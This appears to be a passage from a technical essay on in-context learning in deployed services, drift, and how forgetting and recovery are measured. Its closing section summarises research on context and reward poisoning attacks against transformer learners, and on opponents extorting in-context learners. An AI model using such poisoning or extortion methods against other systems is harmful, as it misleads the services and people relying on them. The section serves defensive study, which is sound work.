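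The four conditions indicate where training would reward an in-context learner, but meeting them all doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Many runs fell short on Wang and colleagues' image task, even though the experimenters had set it up to favor the network.

### An invented service

Suppose a service makes 10,000 decisions a day about one borderline kind of payment. At any time, either 90% of these payments are fraudulent or 90% are legitimate, and nothing in a payment shows which. About every 2,000 decisions, a coin toss picks between the two situations again, and the service isn't told the result. The service finds out whether each payment was fraudulent, including the ones it blocked, and the owner refits the weights every night.

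The weights alone do no better than chance. The records of many days contain both situations about equally often, so the fraud rate across them is about 50%. The owner could fit the weights to the latest period only, but that period would end within the next 2,000 decisions, and the weights would be right only by luck on the other 8,000 or more.

If each outcome instead enters the context before the next decision, the service can use it to detect a switch, since an outcome is nine times as likely in one situation as in the other. Odd payments are common and real switches are rare, so the best learner changes its decisions only once contrary outcomes outnumber confirming ones by about four. That takes roughly five payments after a switch. From then on the service is right 90% of the time, and its average over the day is just under 90%.

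Using context therefore adds about 4,000 correct decisions a day, and training would strongly favor weights that achieve this. Three months of records would contain about 450 periods but only two different situations. A network trained on these records could do very well by storing both situations and using its context only to tell which one holds. Training would favor a more general learner only if the periods differed in many more ways.

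Refitting the weights can come close to the performance of using the context only if it is done often. If the owner refitted the weights every 200 decisions on the latest 200 outcomes, the weights alone would reach about 86%, and the advantage of using the context would shrink from 40 percentage points to 4.

Slow outcomes have a different effect. If they arrive $d$ decisions late, the first $d$ decisions of each period depend on outcomes from an earlier one, which are no better than a guess. For delays of up to 2,000 decisions, the best possible accuracy is about

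$$0.9-0.4\times\frac{d}{2000}.$$

| Delay of outcomes | Time at 10,000 decisions a day | Best accuracy using the context | Gain over ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90% | 40 points |
| 500 decisions | 1.2 hours | 80% | 30 points |
| 1,000 decisions | 2.4 hours | 70% | 20 points |
| 2,000 decisions | 4.8 hours | 50% | None |
| 5,000 decisions | 12 hours | 50% | None |

With a delay of 5,000 decisions, the newest outcome in the context dates from two or three periods ago. Each period's situation is independent of earlier ones, so the best forecast is 50% whatever the context contains. Weights that ignore the context do just as well as weights that use it, and training no longer pushes the model towards in-context learning. But the service also forecasts no better than chance, so an owner shouldn't count the delay as a safety measure.

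The pressure disappears only because old periods carry no information about new ones. If the two situations alternated on a regular schedule, a network could use outcomes from 5,000 decisions ago to infer the current one, and training would reward it for working out the schedule. The history would also stay useful if there were a slower pattern alongside the fast one, such as a particular customer's habits.

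### A classifier without history

A classifier that scores each case separately keeps no memory across a change in the data. In the single-stream argument, its memory has only one state, so every symbol returns it to $m^*$. Every segment is therefore one symbol long, which leaves no later prediction to improve. Such a classifier can adapt only when its owner refits the weights, however fast the data drift.

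The architecture alone doesn't determine whether the service learns from recent payments, though, because history can enter through the inputs. If the owner of the invented service adds to each payment's description the share of the last 20 payments that turned out to be fraudulent, a memoryless classifier can reach nearly 90% by checking whether that share is above one half. Most of the learning then happens in a database query that a programmer wrote on purpose, so it is easy to inspect and switch off.

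Fraud systems do use history in this way. *SR-Fraud* (2026) tested a language-model agent on 16,140 transactions from a real payment service, 813 of them confirmed as fraud. It built features from events before each transaction and removed fields that would have given away the answer. Checking whether outcomes reach the context requires the same care. If the training histories labeled transactions as fraud weeks before the service discovered the fraud, the model would learn to rely on information it won't have in deployment.

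### Recommenders that read a user's history

The deployed services closest to the meta-training setup are recommenders that read a long sequence of a user's past actions. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* (2025) describes ARGUS, a music streaming recommender that reads up to 8,192 past events per listener. In a live comparison, ARGUS increased total listening time by 2.26% and the probability that a user presses "like" on a recommended song by 6.37%.

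The sequence includes the listener's responses to earlier recommendations, so outcomes reach the context. The rule also changes between requests, because each listener has different tastes. This would be true even if nobody's taste ever changed, since the same weights would serve every listener and the model could infer each one's tastes from the history. A recommender can instead store a list of numbers for each known user in its weights, but that doesn't help with a user who joined after the last refit.

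The freshness of the context also matters. ARGUS ran once a day, so an evening's listening might not affect its output until the next run. Its developers later added a smaller real-time version and found further gains from using both. This suggests that a listener's most recent actions carry information that a day-old summary lacks, although the added model could have helped in other ways.

Most large recommenders documented in 2025 and 2026 were also trained on data covering a long period. *OneTrans* (2025) reports a live test of a shopping recommender trained on the past year and a half of data. *SORT* (2026) used only the latest three months, while the model it was tested against had been trained incrementally on more than a year of data. Even three months would cover many changes in fashion, season and price. But these totals don't show how long each training sequence was, and a year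 of data cut into short sequences gives a model little practice in carrying information across a change.

Frequent retraining reduces the need for a learner that follows drift. *TransX Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that its owner retrains and redeploys every day. Its benefits persisted through a five-week test, which the report links to the daily schedule. If tastes shifted over several weeks, daily retraining would begin updating the weights long before the shift ended. Retraining is less suited to a user who suddenly starts looking for baby clothes at noon, because the next version of the weights is hours away and the change affects only one person.

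The need for fast responses is another restraint, and it supports Drexler's point about cost. *Latent Residual Reasoning for Ranking in Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a module that refines a ranking through repeated reasoning steps. Its developers ran only one step in the live service because more would have made responses too slow. This restricts elaborate search more than it restricts in-context learning, since a single pass through the network can use a long history.

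None of these live tests measures how much the models learn from context. They compare one complete system with another, and the new one usually differs in size and training as well as in how it uses history. The TransX team broke down its results by the length of users' histories and found gains for one version in every group, but those gains were over existing production models, so they don't show how much either model improves as a history grows. Run and Ding propose having the recommender rank the same candidate items after two different histories, which would be more informative.

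A recommender's outputs also influence the events that later enter its context, which is how hidden incentives to change users can arise.

### Fraud models and late outcomes

Fraud models that read payment sequences have the memory, but they often lack timely outcomes. A cardholder may not notice a false charge for weeks, and the bank then needs time to report it. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), which presents a payment-risk model, measured reporting delays for payments made in April and May 2026, using labels collected up to late October. A developer who waits that long for reliable labels can't give them to the model as evidence about this week's fraud.

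Blocking also leaves a gap in the data, because a service that refuses a payment usually never learns whether it was fraudulent, much as a bandit player learns nothing about an arm it doesn't pull. The outcomes in the context therefore come from the cases that looked safest. The SR-Fraud test, for example, contained only payments that earlier checks had allowed.

Services usually use outcomes that arrive late to update the model's weights. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how Ant International, a payments company, does this. The company logs payments and their outcomes, reconstructs from these records how fraudsters behave, and uses the reconstruction to generate artificial fraud sequences. It then retrains its detectors on the real and artificial records together and redeploys them. In a 30-day live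 test of two detectors, this slightly improved their ability to rank fraud above legitimate payments. As Drexler describes, a central process learns and the released detector applies the result.

A model can learn to use its history from later payments as well as from fraud labels. TRIDENT-Seq first trains on unlabeled payment sequences by matching the early part of each sequence with what followed. The later payments arrive within hours or days, so they provide feedback long before fraud reports do. With only 10% of the labels available for shopping payments, this first stage raised average precision, which measures how well the model ranks fraud above other payments, from 0.31 to 0.40. Both scores varied considerably, by about 0.07 with the first stage and 0.04 without it.

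Training of this kind favors models that infer the type of customer, even if they never receive a fraud outcome. It is less clear whether such a model would also detect a new type of fraud. In the invented service with a 12-hour delay, the payments themselves did not show which situation held. But if a new fraud campaign changes the amounts or timing of payments, a sequence model can respond to those changes directly.

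### An assistant with memory

A language-model assistant's weights stay fixed between releases, while its users change with every conversation. If the assistant also saves notes about a user and reads them in later conversations, its context can span weeks. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a network that could store information across episodes, and so learn over the long term, as completely hypothetical. Saved notes give an assistant a similar ability, but they store the information as text rather than as activations.

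Memory of this sort doesn't always amount to learning from outcomes. Run and Ding count ordinary chatbot memory as in-context reinforcement learning only if the stored information changes decisions in an environment that the system faces repeatedly. An assistant would qualify if it booked the same person's travel every week, recorded which bookings the person rejected, and then booked differently, but not if it only remembered the person's name.

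Such an assistant may not meet the condition on the training window. If its developer trains it on separate conversations and rewards each one individually, the training does not favor notes that become useful only a month later. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' experiment, the language model kept improving from one attempt to the next only when the reward covered several attempts. A developer who wants an assistant that improves over months would have a reason to lengthen the training window in the same way, which would mean deliberately training an in-context learner.

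However, the assistant's language model learned to use context during its original training on text, before the service had any users. Checking the service's data can show whether further training would strengthen that ability or direct it at particular users, but it can't show that the ability is absent.

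## What happens when the environment changes within the context

A fraud filter or recommender with a long memory will eventually hold records from before a change. These records were accurate when the service stored them, and they look just like the newer ones. A learner can rely on them for too long, or it can discard old records so quickly that it reacts to random variation. On the Bayesian account, its behavior depends on the training tasks. If the rule never changed within a training task, the best predictor for those tasks gives old and new evidence equal weight.

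### Slow and fast forgetting

Suppose a forecaster trained on coins of fixed bias has seen 90 successes in 100 tosses. Its forecast under the coin formula is 91/102, or 0.89. Then the coin changes and produces only failures. After $k$ failures the forecast is $91/(102+k)$, which first drops below one half at the 81st failure. If the forecaster had instead seen 900 successes in 1,000 tosses, the same drop would take 801 failures. Seeing more tosses before the change makes this forecaster slower to adjust, although its forecasts are still the best for the coins it trained on.

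A running estimate reacts faster. It keeps a single number $v$ and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome $r$:

$$v\leftarrow v+\alpha\,(r-v).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves after each outcome. Starting from 0.9, an estimate with $\alpha=0.5$ falls to 0.45 after one failure. With $\alpha=0.1$, it takes six failures to fall below 0.5.

Forgetting faster makes the estimate noisier. If the coin's probability of success is always $p$, the running estimate keeps fluctuating around $p$ with variance $\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,p(1-p)$. The table gives the square root of that variance, the typical size of the error, for $p = 0.9$.

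| Forecaster | Failures in a row before the forecast drops below one half | Typical error if the coin stays at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Counts all 100 tosses equally | 81 | 0.03 |
| Running estimate, $\alpha=0.1$ | 6 | 0.07 |
| Running estimate, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1 | 0.17 |

With $\alpha=0.5$, the forecast drops below one half after every failure, so it is wrong about which outcome is more likely a tenth of the time, even though nothing has changed.

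How quickly a forecaster should adapt depends on how often the coin changes. Suppose a Bayesian forecaster knows that the coin's probability of success is either 0.9 or 0.1, and knows the chance of a swap between them at each toss. After a long run of successes, its predicted probability of success falls below one half after four failures in a row if the chance of a swap is 1 in 1,000, but after only one failure if the chance is 1 in 10. A forecaster that doesn't know the chance of a swap has to infer it from the same outcomes.

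### A bandit whose payoffs jump

Wang and colleagues gave their network this problem in the form of restless bandits, whose reward probabilities jumped rarely in some episodes and often in others. The two arms yielded a reward of 1 with probabilities $p_1$ and $1-p_1$, and the network could infer how often these probabilities jumped only from the rewards it received. An episode lasted 100 pulls according to the paper's text but 150 according to its list of settings.

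Because the best arm changes, regret should be measured against whichever arm is best at each pull. If two arms give a reward with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and these probabilities swap halfway through the episode, each arm averages 0.5. An agent that never switches arms then has no regret compared with the best fixed arm, but it loses an average of 0.4 per pull compared with the arm that is best at the time. Wang and colleagues used the second comparison.

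The network had lower regret than three other algorithms. The first was UCB, with a constant chosen to work well on these bandits. The second was Thompson sampling, which accounted for drift in the payoff probabilities but assumed the same rate of drift in every episode. The third was the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a standard model of animal learning that updates its estimates as in the formula above. It used a fixed learning rate of 0.5, which did best on average.

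Thompson sampling may have done worse than the in-context learner partly because it modeled change as a random walk with normally distributed steps, whereas the example episodes in the paper show sudden jumps. A sampler that modeled jumps and estimated their frequency would have been a stronger baseline.

To find out whether the network changed its speed of learning, Wang and colleagues fitted models to its choices.

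1. They grouped the test episodes into blocks of ten, each block all fast or all slow.
2. They fitted the Rescorla-Wagner rule to the choices in each block, in four versions. Every version had a parameter for how consistently the agent picks the arm with the higher estimate. Two versions also fitted a separate learning rate to each block, while the other two held it at 0.5. One version of each kind added a lapse rate, the share of choices that have nothing to do with the estimates.
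3. They compared the versions with a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters.
4. As a control, they repeated all this on the choices of a real Rescorla-Wagner agent with its rate fixed at 0.5.

The versions with a free learning rate fit the network better, and the fitted rates were higher in the fast blocks. For the control agent, freeing the rate did not improve the fit, and the fits recovered the agent's fixed value. Adding a lapse rate also improved the fit to the network, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the network's procedure is not exactly Rescorla-Wagner.

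The fits don't quite establish that the network estimates how volatile each episode is, since a learner with one fixed assumption about volatility could produce the same pattern. For example, the Bayesian forecaster that assumes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a swap lowers its forecast only from 0.90 to 0.89 after a single failure, but to 0.19 after four in a row. Most failures in slow episodes are isolated, while those in fast episodes more often come in runs, so the forecaster seems to adapt faster in fast episodes even though its assumption about swaps is the same in both.

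The network handled change within an episode much better than a forecaster that counts every past observation equally. But it had trained on the same mixture of fast-changing and slow-changing episodes, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent trained only on fixed payoffs would cope. The result is compatible with both the inference view and the second-learner view. On the inference view, the frequency of jumps is another hidden property of the task, and a well-trained network should respond to it. On the second-learner view, the network adjusts its own learning rate.

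### Testing agents on bandits they did not train on

Wang and colleagues found that training on correlated arms hurts performance on independent ones. The environment did not change within an episode, but the failure has the same source as the slow coin forecaster's. The researchers trained agents on each of five sets of two-armed bandits and tested them on all five. One set had independent arms. In the other four, the two arms' payoff probabilities added up to 1, and the left arm's probability was any value between 0 and 1 ("uniform"), 0.1 or 0.9 ("easy"), 0.25 or 0.75 ("medium"), or 0.4 or 0.6 ("hard").

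All four kinds of correlated training caused this damage, and an example shows how it can happen. Suppose the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the right with 0.9, and the agent has collected 6 rewards in 10 pulls of the left arm. An agent that has learned to expect the two probabilities to sum to 1 estimates the right arm's probability at $1-7/12$, or 0.42, so it stays on the left and loses an average reward of 0.3 per pull. After 60 rewards in 100 pulls, its estimate for the right arm is 0.40, and it is far more confident in it. Only pulls of the right arm could correct the error, but the agent keeps choosing the left because it estimates that the left is better.

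Transfer among the correlated sets went better. Agents trained on easy or medium bandits did well on the uniform set, and on hard bandits they matched or slightly beat agents trained on hard ones. This is not very surprising, because one rule is optimal for all four sets. Under this rule, the agent gives the left arm a point when a left pull is rewarded or a right pull is not, gives the right arm a point otherwise, and pulls whichever arm has more points. Pulling either arm gives the same information about both, so there is never a reason to explore.

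Oddly, agents trained on hard bandits did relatively poorly on the other correlated sets. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the original problem was difficult. The sets share a rule, and an agent that had fully learned it on hard bandits would have played the easy ones perfectly, which supports that explanation. Agents seem to have learned the rule better from clear cases than from noisy ones.

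### Drifting rules and gated attention

For transformers, researchers have worked out more exactly why forgetting helps. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, studied regression tasks in which the rule drifts slowly through the context. Each answer is $y_i=\langle w_i,x_i\rangle$, the inputs $x_i$ multiplied by a list of coefficients $w_i$ and added up, and the coefficients change at every step:

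$$w_i=\gamma\,w_{i-1}+e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is random noise and $\gamma$ is at most 1. After $k$ steps, a share $\gamma^k$ of the old rule is left. With $\gamma=0.95$, only 8% remains after 50 steps, so an example that old is nearly worthless for the next prediction.

Ordinary linear attention adds up the contributions of all past examples with equal weight, much as the coin forecaster counts all its tosses. Gated linear attention shrinks the running sum before it adds the next contribution $c_i$:

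$$S_i=\lambda S_{i-1}+c_i.$$

An example $k$ steps old has weight $\lambda^k$. If $\lambda$ is 0.9, the weight is 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary linear attention.

The best $\lambda$ balances stale examples against noise. In one of the simplified cases that Qin and colleagues analyze, with a very long context and many inputs, the context reduces the prediction error by an amount proportional to

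$$\frac{1-\lambda^2}{(1-\gamma\lambda)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.95$ this is 2.7 at $\lambda=0.5$, 9.0 at $\lambda=0.9$, 10.3 at $\lambda=0.95$ and 5.6 at $\lambda=0.99$, and it falls to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1. A small $\lambda$ discards useful evidence, while a $\lambda$ near 1 lets old examples outweigh it. The best $\lambda$ in this case equals $\gamma$, though Qin and colleagues warn that this need not hold in general.

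Qin and colleagues also proved that an idealized form of gradient descent finds the best weights for a single gated layer if the starting weights meet certain conditions. In simulations with ten inputs and 100 examples per context, random starting weights worked too, and the error depended on the choice of $\lambda$. Adding layers lowered the error further. They suggest that different layers may track the drift at different speeds, but they have no theory for more than one layer.

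Signal engineers have long used filters that forget in a similar way, and the gated layer had lower errors than the two that Qin and colleagues tested. The errors of the least mean squares filter ranged from 0.26 at $\gamma=0.8$ to 1.48 at $\gamma=0.975$. Those of recursive least squares, which has its own forgetting factor, ranged from 0.26 to 1.29. However, each filter used the same setting at every speed of drift, whereas the results for the gated layer cover a range of $\lambda$ for each speed, so tuning the filters for each speed might have narrowed the gap.

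The tests on language are weaker evidence about drift. Qin and colleagues replaced the attention in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with gated or ungated linear attention and trained both versions to label text from examples in the context. The gated version was more accurate at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another. Qin and colleagues attribute this to its ability to cope with changing data. But these tests did not change the labeling rule partway through the context, so the advantage could have another cause.

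A single $\lambda$ also means the model discounts older examples at a fixed rate. With $\lambda=0.9$, its estimate is about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted examples, however long the context is. This wastes data when the rule isn't changing. The full version of gated attention can choose a different gate for each item, but the theory doesn't cover this.

### One abrupt switch

*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (2026) studies a sudden switch instead of a slow drift, and varies how much information the transformer receives about it. Some models receive the position of the switch in advance, and others only after it has happened. A third group receives the range in which the switch can fall, and a fourth receives no information.

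A model comes close to the ideal predictor when the position of the switch is known in advance. Without the exact position, a transformer loses some accuracy before the switch because it hedges against a possible change. After the switch, it makes errors until it has seen several examples of the new rule and gives less weight to the old ones.

Hedging is the right response to a possible switch. Suppose the coefficient is currently 1, and there is a 10% chance that it will be −1 at the next step. Under squared error, the best forecast is the average, 0.8. If no switch comes, this forecast has an error of 0.04, compared with 0 for a forecast of 1. If the switch comes, its error is 3.24 instead of 4. The average error is 0.36 with hedging and 0.40 without it. A model that learns of the switch only afterwards makes one very bad prediction, and then it has the information it needs.

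In one version of the task, the new rule is roughly the old one with its sign reversed, so a learner that knows about the reversal should use the old examples to infer the new rule rather than discard them. The transformer with advance knowledge of the switch position closely matched a Bayesian predictor that uses the old examples this way. It had therefore learned how the two rules in its training tasks were related.

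### What changes, how it unfolds and whether it shows

Results on drift are hard to compare because "nonstationary" covers so many situations. The survey by Run and Ding sorts them by what changes, how the change unfolds, and whether the agent can see it. The change may be in the reward, the way actions lead to results, what the agent can observe, or what an action means. It may be sudden or gradual, or an old situation may return. Someone may announce the change, or the agent may have to infer it from rewards that arrive late or are unreliable.

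| Experiment | What changes | How it unfolds | What the model can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restless bandit, Wang and colleagues | Payoff probabilities | Jumps, rare or frequent | Its own choices and rewards |
| Qin and colleagues | Regression rule | Gradual random drift | Past inputs and answers |
| *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* | Regression rule | One abrupt switch | Past inputs and answers, and in some versions the position of the switch |

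None of the three covers a case common in services, where an old situation comes back. A shopper's interest in garden furniture, for example, may fade in October and return in April. A recommender that forgets quickly would adjust sooner in autumn but would have to learn the interest again in spring.

For this reason Run and Ding define stale evidence by its effect on decisions rather than by its age. An item in the context is valid if using it leads to better decisions in the current environment than ignoring it would, and invalid if using it makes decisions worse. By this definition, the examples from before the sign reversal are valid for a model that knows about the reversal and invalid for one that doesn't.

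Run and Ding's most useful point is that training data always carry an assumption about change. If each training sequence follows a single rule, a model learns that old evidence stays relevant, even if the rule differs between sequences. They suggest checking whether the data include sequences in which useful evidence stops being useful, and whether training rewards the model for changing its behavior when that happens. The basic bandits of 2016 would fail this check, and the restless ones would pass.

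Run and Ding conclude that without training data from changing tasks, a bigger model is unlikely to cope with change reliably. This is plausible, but they argue for it without testing it. It follows from the Bayesian account if training reaches the best predictor for its tasks, and the results on correlated and independent arms also suggest it. A direct test would train one network on fixed payoffs and another on changing ones, then run both on the changing bandit. Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

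The survey also warns about memory written as text, and its argument applies to an assistant that keeps notes on its users. A note such as "prefers the cheapest flight" condenses many bookings into one sentence. If the user gets a better job, the note will look just as plausible as before, and the rejected bookings that could have exposed the change may no longer be on record. This too is reasoning about a likely failure, and Run and Ding don't measure how often it happens. They present one formula that splits regret under change into parts due to movement of the environment, mistakes in managing the context and limits of the model, and they describe it as "not a theorem as stated".

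### Measuring recovery

Average reward can hide a failure to adapt. Suppose a bandit has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and these probabilities swap after pull 180 of 200. An agent that weighs its whole history equally averages 0.9 per pull before the swap, leaving aside its first few pulls, and 0.1 afterwards. A second agent repeats an arm after a reward and switches after a failure. It averages 0.82 per pull, except on the pull right after the swap. Both agents average about 0.82 over the whole game, but in the last 20 pulls the expected total reward is 2.0 for the first agent and 15.8 for the second.

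Run and Ding recommend reporting this total after the change, along with a recovery time. Write $J_t$ for the agent's expected reward at step $t$, $J^*_t$ for that of an agent that knows the current situation, and $\tau$ for the time of the change. The recovery time is

$$T_{\text{rec}}=\min\Bigl\{k\ge 0:\ \frac1w\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J_{\tau+k+i}\ \ge\ \frac{q}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}J^*_{\tau+k+i}\Bigr\}.$$

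This measure is the number of steps until the agent's average reward over a window of $w$ steps reaches a chosen fraction $q$ of the best possible. With $q=0.9$, the target in the example is 0.81. The second agent reaches it after one pull, and the first does not reach it before the game ends.

An agent may recover slowly because new observations are noisy and it needs many of them, or because its old records hold it back. To separate these causes, Run and Ding propose giving the same model two contexts that differ only in the stale material, and measuring the drop in performance. For the forecaster that counts everything, suppose the coin's probability of success has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 and the context holds ten tosses from after the change, one of them a success. The forecast is 2/12, or 0.17. Adding the 100 tosses from before the change, 90 of them successes, raises it to 92/112, or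 0.82. The ten new tosses were enough for a good forecast, so the old records caused the error, even though nobody had planted them.

*When Context Sticks* (2026) uses a design of this kind for transformers. The context begins with examples of a linear function and switches to a quadratic one, or the reverse, and the model must then predict a value of the second function. The experiment varies the number of examples before and after the switch separately, from 0 to 20 each, and averages the error for each combination over 1,000 trials with new functions. Contexts with no examples before the switch are the baseline. If the error grows with the number of earlier examples while the number of later ones is fixed, the earlier examples are interfering.

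A test with one switch still favors a model that ignores everything but the last few examples. Run and Ding therefore want every claim about memory tested both when the model should drop the old evidence and when the original situation returns and the model should use that evidence again. A model that only forgets does well in the first case but has to relearn everything in the second. A model that keeps everything at full weight can use the old evidence in the second case but fails to drop it in the first.

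## What happens when an opponent chooses the data

Unlike a shopper who has simply lost interest in garden furniture, a spammer who rewrites an email is trying to mislead the system that learns from the data. Meta-training doesn't prepare a learner for the spammer, because it raises the average score over tasks drawn at random, and an opponent can always pick the task on which the learner does worst.

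The limit on extra loss from the Bayesian account gives the size of the gap. Measured in bits, with logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for a task with a prior probability of 1/2 and 10 for a task with a prior of 1/1,024. The predictor pays nearly the full amount whenever the data reveal the task, because by Bayes' rule its total extra loss is exactly

$$\log_2\frac{P(\theta^*\mid x_{\le t})}{P(\theta^*)},$$

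and the numerator then approaches 1.

The rare task has little effect on training. It comes up once in 1,024 draws, so the 10 bits lost on it add only about 0.01 to the average loss. An opponent who always picks it makes the predictor lose 10 bits in every context, because each reset erases what the predictor learned.

Even so, this extra loss is fixed at 10 bits per context, while the extra loss on a task left out of training can grow without limit. For example, the extra loss of the predictor that had memorized coins of 0.2 and 0.8 grows with every toss of a coin of 0.6.

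Some opponents can do more than choose the task. They may plant false evidence in the context, or behave well for a while because they know how the learner will respond. A defense against one of these tactics may not work against the other.

### Planted evidence

Suppose the forecaster trained on coins of every bias has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses and forecasts heads with probability 0.667. An opponent adds 20 false tails to the record, and the forecast drops to 8/32, or 0.25. The forecaster has applied its formula correctly, but every toss in training came from the coin, so its prior gives no probability to forged tosses. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, it takes about 40 more real tosses to bring the forecast back to one half.

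The same forgery has less effect when the honest record is long. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, adding 20 false tails lowers the forecast only from 0.700 to 0.686. But an opponent who forges two of every three tosses as tails pulls the forecast towards 0.23, however long the record gets.

In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in transformers trained on linear regression. Each task had 20 inputs and 40 examples, and the opponent altered some examples to obtain a particular wrong answer. Longer contexts helped when the opponent altered a fixed number of examples, but not when the opponent altered a fixed share.

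Anwar and colleagues proved that altering one example can force a transformer with a single layer of linear attention to give any answer. The layer adds up the contributions of its examples and can't discard an outlier, so one extreme example can outweigh the other 39. In eight-layer transformers built like GPT-2, changing the inputs of one example was enough to bring the answer close to the opponent's target, while attacks that changed only the example answers generally had to alter several.

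This opponent had access to the model's weights, so it could compute exactly how each change would affect the model. An opponent without that access might build the attack on a similar model and hope that it carries over. Attacks did carry over between small transformers, but they mostly failed between larger ones that differed only in their random seeds. Attacks designed for gradient descent or for ordinary least squares, the standard statistical method, also didn't transfer well to the GPT-2-style models. Anwar and colleagues take this as a sign that these models run neither algorithm and that two large models trained in the same way may learn different algorithms.

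Rewards are also evidence, and an attacker can alter them. In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) tested this on a decision-pretrained transformer playing five-armed bandits for 500 pulls. Each reward had a 40% chance of being shifted, by an amount that depended on the arm, before the model received it. The attacker learned by trial and error which shifts harmed the model's performance most, and was penalized for exceeding a budget. The table gives regret in true rewards, and random play would have a regret of about 167.

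| Strategy | Regret with honest rewards | Regret against an attacker trained on that strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| A version of UCB designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | 11.5 | 59.4 |

Thompson sampling did best with unaltered rewards and worst under attack. The transformer lost the least of the four methods under attack, but its regret was still five times as high as without the attack.

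### Opponents that adapt to the learner

Suppose a purchasing program chooses between a supplier that delivers half the time and a newcomer, whose reliability it estimates with the coin formula. The newcomer delivers 50 orders in a row and then stops delivering. The program doesn't switch suppliers until the 51st failure. If all the orders have the same value, the program loses little, because the other supplier would also have delivered about 50 of the 101 orders. If the first 50 orders are worth 1 each and the later ones 20 each, the program receives goods worth 50 and loses 1,020.

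Forgetting faster, which helps with drift, only partly solves the problem. A program that keeps a running estimate with a learning rate of 0.5 drops the newcomer after one or two failures. But if it ever tries the newcomer again, a single small delivery raises the estimate back above 0.6, and the newcomer can repeat the trick.

The iterated prisoner's dilemma allows a subtler kind of exploitation. Suppose both players get 3 per round if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets nothing. In 2012, Press and Dyson described strategies of extortion for this game. One of them cooperates with these probabilities:

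- 11/13 after a round in which both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the other player defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the other player cooperated
- 0 after both defected

When the extorter's opponent always defects, both players end up with 1 per round. When the opponent always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extorter averages 3.73. Cooperating is therefore the opponent's best reply, although the extorter gains three times as much from it. A learner that looks for the best reply to each opponent will cooperate and be extorted.

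Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained such a victim on this type of game, with 100 rounds per game, against opponents that followed simple random rules. The network learned to work out its opponent's rule within a game and switch to the best reply. They then froze the network and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to extort the network and took the larger share of the reward.

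Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had studied the same weakness in learners that update their weights between games. The exploiting agent could see several games in a row, so it could see how the other agent learned. Freezing the learner's weights prevents an opponent from exploiting weight updates, but the opponent can still steer the learner through its context.

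When Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that played half their games against random rule-followers and half against another learner also ended up cooperating. If the agents were told whom they faced, or never met the rule-followers, they settled into mutual defection. Adapting in context thus exposed agents to extortion but also made cooperation possible. However, both extorters were still updating their weights. A deployed learner with fixed weights is vulnerable to extortion by an opponent that continues to train, as the frozen victim was.

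### Training against attackers

The most direct remedy is to include attacks in meta-training, so that the learner's prior allows for false evidence. Sasnauskas and colleagues took the pretrained transformer and repeated three steps across 200 bandits.

1. The model plays each bandit while that bandit's own attacker alters some of the rewards.
2. Each attacker adjusts its shifts to lower the model's true reward.
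3. The model trains to name the best arm from the altered history.

After 20 rounds, regret under attack was 24.2 instead of 59.4, while regret with honest rewards rose from 11.5 to 13.0. The test used attackers that had trained against a different copy of the model. The protection also worked against stronger attacks of the same kind. A model trained against attackers with a budget of 1 had a regret of 34.9 against a budget of 5, compared with 58.7 for the ordinary model.

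The trained model did no better than the ordinary one against another kind of attack, random shifts (38.7 and 37.2). Sasnauskas and colleagues also built adaptive attackers, which use the history of play to vary their alterations. The table comes from a longer experiment with 400 rounds of training.

| Model | Honest rewards | Fixed shifts | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
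| Trained against fixed shifts | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training against fixed shifts gave no reliable protection from the adaptive attacker, since the two regrets differ by less than their margins of error of about 20. Training against adaptive attackers helped, but that model did worse than the other trained model on both honest rewards and fixed shifts.

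Even a perfectly trained learner could not correct for some forgeries. Suppose half the recorded tosses are heads, and the learner knows that 40% of the record is forged but not whether the forgeries favor heads or tails. The honest tosses could then be anywhere from 17% to 83% heads, and more data would not narrow that range.

A prior with more structure can reduce the damage from false rewards. In another experiment, the rewards of ten arms all depended on the same two hidden numbers, so a false reward for one arm tended to conflict with the evidence from the others. Adversarial training cut regret under attack from 71.4 to about 2.5. Sasnauskas and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the prior, which makes implausible corruption ineffective. A narrow prior can protect a learner from forged evidence about a likely task, although it hurts the learner when the opponent picks an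 unlikely one.

In the regression experiments, Anwar and colleagues also found that training transformers on contexts with three altered examples made them much more robust to contexts with seven. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) cites similar work on text, in which training with short hostile additions to the context improved resistance to longer ones. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, though, training against altered answers gave only modest protection against altered inputs, and vice versa. Training against altered answers moderately reduced accuracy on unaltered contexts, while training against altered inputs reduced it very little.

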